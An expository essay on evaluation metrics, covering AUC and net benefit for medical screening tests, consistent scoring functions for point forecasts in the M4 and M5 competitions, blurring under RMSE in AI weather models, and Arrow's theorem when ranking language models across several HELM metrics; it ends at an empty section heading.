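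However, the threshold in this account does not depend on the costs. Someone who knew that a miss would be disastrous would be no more likely than anyone else to set a low threshold. Even a classifier that ranked every case perfectly would have an expected loss of 1/4 in one version of the calculation, because the user would so often set the threshold wrongly. Flach and colleagues show that AUC then reflects the average of recall and specificity over all these thresholds. This treats the two error rates as equally important, which is also why one miss counted as much as nine false alarms above.

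*Towards ROC Curves in Cost Space* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) gives another coherent interpretation of AUC, in which the threshold does respond to costs. The user flags a share of people equal to the cost of a miss divided by the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the user flags 90% of people. Expected loss is again a linear function of AUC. But at that cost ratio, a clinic following this rule would flag 90% of people even if its test were perfect and only 10% had the disease.

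Flach and colleagues do not consider the H-measure a clear improvement. They show that it is a variant of an existing metric, the area under Drummond and Holte's cost curve. The H-measure uses a Beta distribution instead of a uniform one and depends on the share of positives. They do not think either change is better justified than the original.

Hand's criticism does not apply to AUC when it is used to measure ranking. The probability that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one involves no costs, and Flach and colleagues note that AUC is coherent in this sense. Hand and Anagnostopoulos also limit the criticism to decisions that depend only on a person's own score and a threshold, so it does not cover a hospital that gives its 20 free beds to the 20 patients with the highest scores.

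The charge of incoherence still holds for people who choose a classifier by AUC and then set its threshold by the costs of errors. Under the coherent readings of AUC, users set thresholds in ways that a clinic with some idea of its costs would have good reason to avoid. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later gave the more practical advice to set thresholds in the way that fits what one knows about the costs, then compare the expected losses.

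### Net benefit

A clinic can avoid hidden prices by stating the cost itself. Net benefit, which is common in medical research, does this through the threshold t, the lowest probability of disease at which the clinic would act. At a threshold of 10%, as with ADNEX, a false alarm counts for a ninth as much as a case. In general:

net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × t/(1 − t)

where n is the number of people. The results for the two tests, per 1,000 people, are:

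| Threshold | False alarms as bad as one miss | A | B | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 55 | 76 | 53 |
| 10% | 9 | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 38 | 5 | −125 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 21 | −59 | −286 |

A figure of 55 means the test does as much good as one that finds 55 cases with no false alarms. Flagging nobody always gives zero, so at a threshold of 30% the clinic would do better with no test than with B. A and B have equal figures at a threshold of 11.5%, where a miss is again as bad as 7.7 false alarms.

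A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. For these tests, the clinic should flag everyone if a miss is worse than 108 false alarms, use B between 108 and 7.7, use A between 7.7 and 1.5, and flag nobody below 1.5. This can settle a dispute even when people disagree about exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one doctor thinks a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms and another thinks 50, they should both choose B. Similarly, Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX had a higher net benefit than advanced surgery for everyone or for no one at every threshold between 5% and 40%, the range clinicians had proposed.

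### Adding accuracy, F1 and other metrics

Reporting more of the usual metrics would not have shown the clinic which test to choose. B has higher recall and AUC, while A has higher precision, accuracy and F1. A is ahead on three of the five metrics, but B is still better if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, expect this sort of disagreement because metrics penalise errors differently, and conclude that the choice of metric should depend partly on how bad each kind of error is.

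In *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, Baker, Bosch and colleagues nevertheless make a good case for keeping AUC as one metric among several. Replying to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, who in 2023 criticised the use of AUC in high-stakes risk assessment, they argue that much of the criticism would apply to any metric used alone. A model can be biased against a group or lead to a useless intervention whichever metric its developers used.

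Defenders of AUC particularly oppose replacing it with accuracy, which depends heavily on how common the positive class is. AUC always has a chance level of 0.5, which makes it easier to compare results between datasets. It may also be useful when developers don't yet know which threshold people will use, or plan to set different thresholds for different groups. AUC doesn't measure what a miss costs a clinic, but it is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can distinguish the two classes at all.

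Baker and colleagues also concede that several metrics can't be used to select a single model unless they all agree or someone averages them, and the average is then "a single hard-to-interpret metric". They consider AUC useful but advise against relying on it alone. That advice is sensible for understanding a model, but a clinic that has to buy one test still needs a way to weigh the metrics.

Van Calster and colleagues are more selective about which metrics to add. They apply two criteria to each of 32 metrics. The first is whether the metric is proper, which means that on average no wrong set of probabilities can score better than the correct ones. The second is whether the metric either measures only statistical performance or correctly accounts for the costs of errors. Seventeen metrics meet both criteria, including AUC and net benefit. F1 is the only one that meets neither.

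Accuracy, like the other metrics that count correct and incorrect classifications, is improper at most thresholds that matter in medicine. Suppose a woman has a 20% probability of cancer and her clinic flags patients when their risk exceeds 10%. The clinic should flag her, but her tumour is probably benign, so doing so will usually reduce accuracy. A model that wrongly estimated her risk at 5% would not flag her, and would be more accurate on average.

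This happened with ADNEX. Its probabilities were too low, so Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it to match the outcomes in their data. At the 10% threshold, accuracy then fell from 79% to 69%, and F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.76. Their sensitivity and specificity figures imply that the recalibrated model missed 7 cancers instead of 20 but flagged 269 benign tumours instead of 164, or about 8 extra false positives for each extra cancer found. A 10% threshold means accepting up to 9 false positives per cancer found, so the change was worth making, and net benefit rose from 0.443 to 0.444. A hospital that relied on accuracy and F1 would have kept the worse version, and would have been more confident in that choice because the two metrics agreed.

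The metrics that Van Calster and colleagues advise against fall into three groups:

- **Metrics based on classifications at one threshold.** These include accuracy, balanced accuracy, the Youden index, the diagnostic odds ratio, kappa, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient. F1 has the further faults that it leaves out true negatives and changes if someone swaps the labels of the two classes. Sensitivity and specificity are acceptable as description if researchers report them together, and so are the positive and negative predictive values.
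- **Partial areas and the area under the precision-recall curve.** Researchers often recommend these when positives are rare. Van Calster and colleagues object that they bring in costs indirectly, by leaving out true negatives or part of the ROC curve, without saying what the costs are.
- **The discrimination slope and the mean absolute prediction error.** Both are improper even though they use the probabilities themselves.

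Baker and colleagues disagree about the second group. They suggest the partial AUC when only some thresholds are of interest. It removes irrelevant parts of the curve, but users define the relevant part by a minimum sensitivity or specificity. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the same minimum can correspond to very different thresholds, and therefore costs, in different settings.

### When people can agree only on a range of costs

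In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should judge a classifier by the consequences of the decisions people make with it. They ask whether the user makes each decision independently or has a fixed number of places to fill, and whether the user knows the threshold when choosing the model.

They recommend net benefit when decisions stand alone and the threshold is known, and AUC when the number of places is fixed but unknown. When decisions stand alone and the threshold is uncertain, which they consider the most common situation in practice, they recommend proper metrics such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative). Apart from a constant factor, the Brier score equals the average loss over all values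 of c when users set the threshold to c.

Few researchers do this. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. More than half of the papers on binary classifiers at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, reported accuracy. AUC was the most common metric at CHIL, a health conference. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score or similar metrics. Some of these choices may have been good ones, since a test of a new training method on a standard dataset may not involve a real decision. But when there is a real decision to make, accuracy is a strange default, because it is correct only when both errors are equally bad.

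The ordinary Brier score also has a weakness. As Assel and colleagues pointed out in 2017, it averages over every possible cost, including many that no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues solve this by averaging only over a range that users consider plausible. They move any probability outside the range to the nearest end of the range, compute the Brier score, subtract the score that perfect predictions would get if adjusted the same way, and divide by the width of the range.

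They tried this on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors can use these predictions to decide who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Guidelines differ on how high a woman's risk should be before she takes it, with proposed thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. They compared two logistic regression models with two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The researchers had modified one of these versions to focus on a threshold of 2%.

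Over all thresholds, the modified version had the worst Brier score, at 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others. Its AUC of 0.591 was also below that of both regression models. But for thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, it had the lowest loss, with a bounded Brier score of 0.000545 compared with 0.000662 for the other three. Moderate changes to this range did not affect the result. Doctors could therefore agree to use this model while disagreeing about whom to treat. They would have to choose again for a treatment with much worse side effects, because the modified model's losses rise steeply at higher thresholds.

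## Forecasts that cannot be best on every error measure

A forecast is often a single number, such as how many units of a product a shop will sell tomorrow. Two people who agree on the probability of every outcome can still forecast different numbers, and each number can be best on a different metric.

Suppose two employees agree that the shop has a 60% chance of selling none of a product tomorrow and a 40% chance of selling 10. One forecasts 0 and the other forecasts 4. The absolute error is the size of the gap between forecast and outcome, and the squared error is that gap multiplied by itself.

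| Forecast | Error if demand is 0 | Error if demand is 10 | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 40 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.4 | 28 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 24 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60 |

A forecast of 0 has the lowest average absolute error. Raising a forecast by one unit adds one unit of error if demand turns out lower and removes one if it turns out higher. Demand here is more likely to be 0, so raising the forecast increases the error on average. The best forecast by this measure is the median, which demand is equally likely to fall above or below.

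The forecast of 4 has the lowest expected squared error. For any forecast x, this error is the variance of demand plus the squared distance between x and the mean, or 24 + (x − 4)² here. It is lowest when x is the mean.

The employees could keep records for years and each would still be ahead on one metric. Reporting both metrics doesn't help them choose, and the compromise forecast of 2 isn't the best on either metric.

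The shop may need both numbers. To predict total sales over 300 such days, it should add up the 4s to get 1,200, because adding up the 0s would predict no sales at all. But if the product spoils overnight and an unsold unit costs as much as a lost sale, the shop should stock none. If a lost sale costs more than one and a half times as much as an unsold unit, it should stock 10. Stocking 4 is never the cheapest choice when each unsold unit and each lost sale has a fixed cost.

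### Naming the target in advance

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) shows how badly four common metrics can mislead when nobody has said which number the forecasters should report. Gneiting simulates 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset whose long-run average is 1. A statistician knows exactly how the values arise and forecasts the true mean each day. An optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Two of the metrics are percentage-style errors. The absolute percentage error divides the gap between the forecast and the actual value by the actual value, and the relative error divides it by the forecast.

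| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Statistician who knows the metric in advance | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist beats the statistician on two metrics and the optimist beats her on a third, although neither has any day-to-day information about the asset. In the last row, she has the same knowledge but adjusts her forecast to each metric, and neither of them beats her on any metric. For absolute error she reports the median, which is 0.455 times the mean. For relative error she reports 2.366 times the mean. For absolute percentage error she reports almost zero, because the asset's value is sometimes tiny and any larger forecast would then be wrong by an enormous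 percentage.

In the three most recent of the four business surveys that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used this last metric, absolute percentage error. Squared error and absolute error were each less common. Few business series come as close to zero as this asset does, but the metric generally favours low forecasts.

Gneiting's remedy depends on two definitions. A functional is a rule that turns a probability distribution into a single number, such as its mean, its median or the level that demand has a 90% chance of staying below. A scoring function, which measures the error of a single-number forecast, is consistent for a functional if forecasters always get their best expected score by reporting that functional of the distribution they believe is right. Squared error is consistent for the mean, and absolute error for the median. Consistent scoring functions are the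 single-number counterpart of the proper metrics that Van Calster and colleagues require for probabilities.

An evaluator can therefore either announce the scoring function in advance and let forecasters work out what to report, or ask for a particular functional and use a scoring function consistent for that functional. Gneiting writes that asking for "some" forecast and then applying "some" set of scoring functions "is not a meaningful endeavor".

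The second option is not always available. A functional is elicitable if some scoring function gives the best expected score only to forecasters who report it. Means and medians are elicitable, but conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance of the average loss in the worst cases, is not. If a bank asks its analysts for that number alone, no error measure will always give the best expected score to the analyst who gets it right.

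Using several metrics is less of a problem when they share a target. Gneiting gives a formula for the scoring functions that are consistent for the mean:

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where x is the forecast, y is the outcome and φ is any convex function. Choosing φ(y) = y² gives squared error, and other choices give other metrics. An average of such metrics is also consistent for the mean, so forecasters still know what to report. The metrics can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, because they penalise errors of different sizes to different degrees, but they don't reward different answers from people with the same beliefs.

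### The average score in the M4 competition

M4 was the fourth in a series of forecasting competitions named after their main organiser, Spyros Makridakis. In 2018 it asked entrants to forecast 100,000 series, mostly from economics, finance, demographics and industry. The University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page explains that the rules ranked single-number forecasts by a combined score, the overall weighted average (OWA), and that the results also listed its two components:

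- **sMAPE**, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the actual value.
- **MASE**, the mean absolute scaled error, divides the average absolute error by the average error of a naive method on the series' past values. The naive method repeats the previous value, or the value from the same season a year earlier. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed it as a better way to compare series on different scales.

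The organisers divided an entrant's average sMAPE and MASE by those of Naive2, a simple benchmark that repeats the last value after adjusting for the season, and took the mean:

OWA = ½ × (sMAPE / sMAPE of Naive2 + MASE / MASE of Naive2)

The organizers of the M4 forecasting competition ranked entries by OWA, an average of two error measures, sMAPE and MASE, each taken relative to a benchmark. They averaged the two because they could produce different rankings even though their correlation was about 0.90, according to Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) in *A Note on the Robustness of Performance of Methods and Rankings*. For example, in the top ten listed in *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020), Jaganathan and Prakash had the second-best sMAPE, a 6.8% improvement on a standard benchmark, but came fourth on OWA. Slawek Smyl of Uber came first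 on both.

M4 ranked its entrants by an average of two error measures, MASE and sMAPE. In a commentary on the competition, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, Kolassa (2020) objected that there is no best forecast until someone chooses the measure. Averaging two measures leaves forecasters without a clear number to aim at. MASE is rescaled absolute error, so the median minimises it. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you’re precise?* (2019) says "we don't know" which statistic minimises sMAPE.

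The two targets can be far apart. Suppose demand will be 1 with a probability of 30%, 4 with a probability of 25%, or 20 with a probability of 45%. The median is 4, and forecasting it gives an expected absolute error of 8.1, compared with 9.7 for a forecast of 20. But 20 is the best forecast on sMAPE, with an expected score of 88% compared with 96% for a forecast of 4. Which of the two does better on OWA depends on how the formula weights sMAPE against absolute error. That weighting is unrelated to how anyone would use the forecast. It depends partly on the errors Naive2 made on the 100,000 series after the deadline, which entrants could only estimate.

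Kolassa repeats the argument in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), using a skewed distribution of demand. The best forecast is 2 for squared error, 1.678 for absolute error and 0.693 for absolute percentage error. Retailers often also want the forecasts for individual products or stores to add up to the forecast for the total. If two products have this distribution and sell independently, the best forecast of their total is 4 for squared error, the sum of the separate forecasts. For absolute error it is 3.672, while the separate forecasts add up to 3.356. For absolute percentage error it is 2.674, almost twice the sum of 1.386. A retailer therefore can't have both consistent totals and the lowest percentage error in this example.

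Egrioglu and Fildes found that the M4 ranking also changes when each method is scored by its median error across series instead of its mean, which a few series with very large errors dominate. The second-placed team, Montero-Manso and colleagues, then overtook Smyl. This is weak evidence against the original ranking because their new scores were so close, at 0.8037 and 0.8048. *The M4 competition* (Petropoulos and Makridakis, 2020) reports that a test based on average ranks could not separate the top five methods statistically, so changes of order within that group may mean very little.

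### When the choice of measure matters

Many forecasters doubt that the choice of error measure makes much practical difference. Koutsandreas, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), two of whom had helped run M4, tested this in a large empirical study, *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*. They asked whether the ranking of methods changes significantly with the error measure, and whether methods do worse when they are fitted with one measure and judged by another. The discrepancies they found between measures were small, especially between measures of the same type.

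Robert Fildes and Makridakis had taken a similar view in *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988). They argued that people use a single forecast for so many purposes that matching the error measure to the forecast's use is impractical, and that there was little evidence that matching would change competition results. They also objected to squared error because the methods that did well on it in the first Makridakis competition owed this to a few of the 1,001 series, whose values were much larger than the rest.

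These findings are compatible with Gneiting's mathematics. If high and low outcomes are about equally likely, the mean and the median are nearly equal, so a method that gets closer to one also gets closer to the other. Most standard methods also produce the same forecast whichever measure the judges use. Someone choosing among such methods for steady monthly series probably doesn't need to worry about which measure is used.

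Kolassa's objection matters much more for skewed data. If a product sells nothing on most days, a forecast of zero every day has the lowest absolute error, but a shop that relied on that forecast would never order the product. The next competition, M5, used 42,840 series of unit sales at Walmart. Many of them contained a lot of zeros, so the organisers chose an error measure that favours forecasts close to the mean (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*).

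The choice of error measure also matters when entrants adapt to it. Petropoulos and Makridakis report that the winners of M4's weekly category tuned their software with an indicator that matched the competition's error measure. The winners also corrected doubtful forecasts by hand, so it is unclear how much the matching helped.

Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, points out that the second-placed entry beat a simple benchmark on only 6.7% of the series, even though M5 used squared error throughout. The entry forecast only whole numbers, which is a handicap when a product sells an average of 0.4 units a day. It could still come second because the competition also scored forecasts of total sales for stores, states and product categories, and gave some series more weight than others.

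The same commentary gives a good reason to care less about accuracy. Suppose a shop has no stock of a product and will sell 3 units this week. A forecast of 4 is more accurate than a forecast of 6, but if the product comes in packs of 8, the shop will order one pack either way. Kolassa looked at 929 products at a European retailer and found that only 168 came singly, while 381 came in packs of 12. For many of these products, two forecasts could score differently on every metric and still lead to the same order.

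One forecast has many users, as Fildes and Makridakis say, and this is also a reason to ask for more than one number. According to Egrioglu and Fildes, Kolassa suggested full probability distributions, and the M4 organisers replied that a future competition could ask for intervals at several confidence levels. *The M5 uncertainty competition* describes a later contest that asked for nine quantiles of future sales, ranging from the level that sales had a 0.5% chance of falling below to the level they had a 99.5% chance of falling below. A manager can use a high quantile to avoid empty shelves or a lower one to avoid waste.

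M5 also averaged the errors on these nine quantiles into one score, but each error scored a different quantile and was consistent for it, so forecasters could do their best on all nine at once. The fault in M4's average was that two measures scored the same number, and the best forecast on one could differ from the best forecast on the other. Researchers still use the M4 average, for instance in *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026).

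### Weather models and blurred forecasts

AI weather models predict wind, temperature and humidity at many places at once, and developers often judge them by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. RMSE rewards blurred forecasts when a storm's position is uncertain.

Suppose a storm will bring winds of 40 metres per second to one of two towns and 10 to the other, and each town is equally likely to get the stronger wind. A forecaster who picks a town is exactly right half the time and otherwise wrong by 30 in both towns, so the expected squared error, added over the two towns, is 900. A forecaster who predicts 25 for both is always wrong by 15 in each, for a total of 450. The second forecast has half the squared error, but it predicts wind speeds that neither town will have and misses the dangerous wind.

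Training a model on squared error pushes it towards forecasts like the second one, because the mean of the possible outcomes at each place gives the lowest expected error. At longer lead times there are more possible storm positions to average over, so the forecast storms become weaker and smoother. Adding RMSE for more variables would still favour such forecasts, because the mean also scores best for each of those variables.

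*ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings by RMSE with rankings by physical structure. It tested six AI models and GFS, a conventional forecasting system, on 820 heatwaves, cold spells, periods of heavy rain and tropical cyclones from 2022 to 2025. From each forecast, the researchers calculated quantities that depend on several variables or places together, such as how fast winds gather moisture into a region. They compared these quantities with their values in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and converted the errors into a Physics Score from 0 to 100.

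The two kinds of ranking mostly agreed. Their overall rank correlation was 0.893, about what three swaps between neighbours would produce in a ranking of seven systems. For every system and every type of event, forecasts with lower RMSE also tended to have higher Physics Scores. When Wang and colleagues varied the weights and the tolerance for errors, the rankings for all four types of event stayed the same.

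Agreement was weaker for tropical cyclones, at 0.703. The model FengWu had the best Physics Score for heat, cold and rain but came fifth for cyclones, where Aurora was best. For cyclones, Aurora was best at predicting the winds around the centre, while GraphCast was best at predicting the warmth of the core. For one cyclone, Meari, the RMSEs of Pangu and GraphCast differed by at most 10% on each of 15 variables, but their Physics Scores differed by 9.5 points. In one heatwave, Aurora's RMSE was 26% higher than FourCastNet 3's, but Aurora had the better Physics Score, 59 to 46. Wang and colleagues selected these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such gaps occur.

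Part of the agreement may come from how the Physics Scores are built. Each is based on the RMSE of a derived quantity, so a realistic band of moisture in the wrong place is still penalized twice, once where the band is missing and once where it was wrongly forecast. A blurred band may score better. For cyclones, Wang and colleagues aligned the centre of each forecast storm with that of the real one, which removes the penalty for position. This could be one reason the rankings agree less for cyclones.

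Asking for probabilities avoids the pressure to blur forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a contest for AI models that, according to ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, scores probability forecasts against what the historical climate record would predict. A model can then give each town a 50% chance of the storm instead of predicting a moderate wind in both. But the contest calculates the score separately at each place and time. Two models that each give both towns a 50% chance would therefore get the same score, even if one predicts that the storm will hit exactly one town and the other predicts that it will hit both or neither. An emergency service with one rescue team would plan very differently for those two forecasts. Some measures score the whole pattern together, but in 2022 Kolassa described their development as still "in its infancy".

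## Ranking language models on several metrics at once

People use the same language model to answer questions, write code and summarise documents, and care about its speed and cost. Evaluators therefore record many metrics for each model. Most readers still want to know which model is best, so somebody has to combine the metrics into one ranking.

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a Stanford University project that began publishing results in November 2022. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's original goal as testing every model the team had access to on a representative set of tasks, with metrics for accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The project went into maintenance mode in June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Its published results are still useful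 for studying how to combine metrics, because HELM gave the models the same tests.

### A ranking that goes round in a circle

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, used HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They treated each metric as a voter who ranks the models from best to worst. For the subject Formal Logic, three of the models had these results:

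| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Lower is better for time and length. A simple way to combine the three metrics is to compare two models at a time and prefer the one that does better on at least two metrics. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. But GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so the ranking is cyclic, and whichever model comes first, another beats it on two of the three metrics. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections in 1785.

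Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Cycles are therefore easy to find but not necessarily common, because the search covered every trio of metrics from a list of six and every trio of models with complete data, and a single cycle was enough for a subject to count. Their test of accuracy, time and length on 83 sets of models in every subject is a better guide to how often cycles occur. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 3,825 of these 4,731 cases, or 81%. In another 140, one model beat all the others despite a cycle among the models below it.

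The Formal Logic cycle is also of little help in choosing a model. GPT-4 answered 65% of the questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 40%, but GPT-4 lost to GPT-3.5 because it was 0.08 seconds slower and its answers were a fraction of a byte longer. A byte is about one character, and the answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter, so hardly anyone would care about length here. Majority voting ignores the size of each gap and counts length as much as accuracy.

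### Average ranks and win rates

Evaluators can avoid cycles by giving each model a single score and sorting the models by it. One option is a model's average rank across the metrics. Another is the Borda count, in which the lowest-ranked model on each metric gets no points, the next one up gets one point, and so on. A third is the mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the metrics or tasks.

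These three methods give the same order when there are no ties. A model ranked r out of n beats n − r others, so its win rate is (n − r)/(n − 1), and moving up one place always adds the same amount, 1/(n − 1).

The drawback of ranking models by their average rank across metrics is that the order of two models can depend on a third. Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models on High School World History by their average rank for accuracy, time and length. Claude-3-Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 and finished last. Claude-3-Opus dropped to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, although none of the original models' scores had changed. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude-3-Opus's rank for time but not GPT-3.5's.

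Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects. This count is generous, because 15 models make 105 pairs and a subject was counted if any one pair was reversed.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example that shows the mechanism more fully. Here the voters are nine tasks, and model D joins later:

| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after D joins |
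|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D joins, A and B each win 10 comparisons and C wins 7. Adding D gives B nine more wins, because D never beats B, but gives A only six, so B leads A by 19 to 16. (Zhang and Hardt give A 17 wins, which doesn't change the order.) Yet A still beats B on six of the nine tasks, as it did before D joined.

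### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no cleverer way of combining rankings can avoid all such problems. Suppose there are at least three models and at least two metrics, and a rule turns the metrics' rankings into an overall ranking. The theorem says that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings (universal domain).
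- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles (social ordering).
- If one model beats another on every metric, it also ranks higher overall (weak Pareto).
- No single metric decides the order of every pair of models regardless of the other metrics (non-dictatorship).
- The overall order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each metric, and not on any other model (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

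Majority voting breaks the condition that rankings contain no cycles, and average rank breaks the condition that the order of two models not depend on other models. Ranking by accuracy alone meets both conditions, but then no other metric can affect the ranking. Zhang and Hardt prove a version of the theorem with tasks instead of metrics.

The theorem applies only to rules that use the order of the models and ignore the size of the gaps. Averaging the scores themselves avoids the problem, since adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages. But when the scores are in different units, the ranking can depend on which units the evaluator chooses. If an evaluator subtracts time in seconds from accuracy in the Formal Logic example, Qwen1.5 gets 0.17 and narrowly beats GPT-4, which gets 0.16. If the evaluator measures time in minutes, GPT-4 wins by 0.64 to 0.48. As with the clinic's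 screening tests, someone has to decide how much one kind of failure matters compared with another.

### Diverse tasks make rankings less stable

Zhang and Hardt also measured how serious these problems are in practice. They gave each benchmark a diversity score, which is 0 if all its tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings are as varied as random ones. They then searched for changes that kept the existing models in the same order on every task but altered the overall ranking as much as possible.

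For 11 benchmarks that use win rates, including three from HELM, researchers took the top fifth of the models and added weaker ones. In more than half of these benchmarks, this could move at least one top model up or down the top group's ranking by at least half its length. For seven benchmarks that average scores, the researchers replaced some of the correct answers in the test data with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models on a task but should not change their order.

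More diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed order was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed common sense, mathematics and science questions, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst change reversed the order of 54% of model pairs. SuperGLUE, a set of more similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst change reversed 12%.

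These are worst cases, and the search could randomise 99% of a task's answers. When at least half of the answers had to stay correct, the figure for the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%. Calling the change "irrelevant" is also questionable for averaged scores, because randomising half of a task's answers halves the gaps between models on that task, which affects the ranking in the same way as halving the task's weight. So Zhang and Hardt's result for these benchmarks amounts to the claim that weights matter more when tasks disagree, which is almost bound to be true. In practice, this means that adding a very different task provides new information about the models but also makes their overall order depend more on the weight given to that task.

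### When metrics line up

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics don't produce every combination. In 1948, Duncan Black showed that majority voting works well when rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged along a line, such as from smallest to largest, so that on every metric, models get steadily worse as you move away from the best one in either direction.

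To see why this prevents cycles, suppose there are three metrics, and take the best model on each. Any model to the left of the middle one loses to it on at least two metrics: the one where the middle model is best and the one whose best model is furthest right. The same argument works for models to its right, so the middle model beats all the others. Removing it and repeating the argument gives the rest of the ranking. The argument works for any odd number of metrics if there are no ties.

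Gordienko and colleagues give an example from the subject Human Aging:

| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

Each metric has a different winner, but the rankings are single-peaked in the order shown. With three models, it is enough for single-peakedness that one model never comes last, and here GPT-4-0613 never does. (In the Formal Logic example, every model comes last on some metric.) Majority voting puts GPT-4-0613 first, GPT-3.5 second and GPT-4-1106 third.

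They tested 3,486 settings, each combining a set of models with a set of three to six metrics. In 1,426 of them, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects, far more than chance would produce. With five models and three metrics, for example, rankings were single-peaked in 59% of cases, compared with 11% for random rankings. Consistent rankings are therefore often possible, probably far more often than someone who has read only about the impossibility theorem would expect.

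Much of this success comes from metrics that measure nearly the same thing. Four of the six metrics were versions of accuracy that differed in how strictly they matched the model's text to the correct answer. Of the 415 settings with only these metrics, 411 (99%) were single-peaked throughout, compared with 1,015 of the 3,071 settings (33%) that included time or length. When Gordienko and colleagues broke ties at random, the overall figure fell from 41% to 30%.

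The majority ranking was consistent 99.94% of the time with two versions of accuracy plus either time or length, but 81% of the time with one version of accuracy plus both time and length. In the first case, the two accuracy metrics are nearly identical and usually form the majority, so the result is mostly the accuracy ranking.

The results were less encouraging when Gordienko and colleagues compared seven conventional classifiers on accuracy, training time and prediction time. None of the 80 datasets was single-peaked. Majority voting still gave a consistent ranking on 40 of them, and on another 21 one model beat all the others. When no model does, Gordienko and colleagues recommend finding the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it, then choosing from that group according to the priorities of the application.

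A consistent ranking can still be a bad one. In the Human Aging example, GPT-3.5 ranks above GPT-4-1106 because it is 0.09 seconds faster and its answers are about a hundredth of a byte shorter, even though it is 9 percentage points less accurate. Adding or removing other models would never reverse this order, but few people with a question about ageing would agree with it.

### One number for general capability

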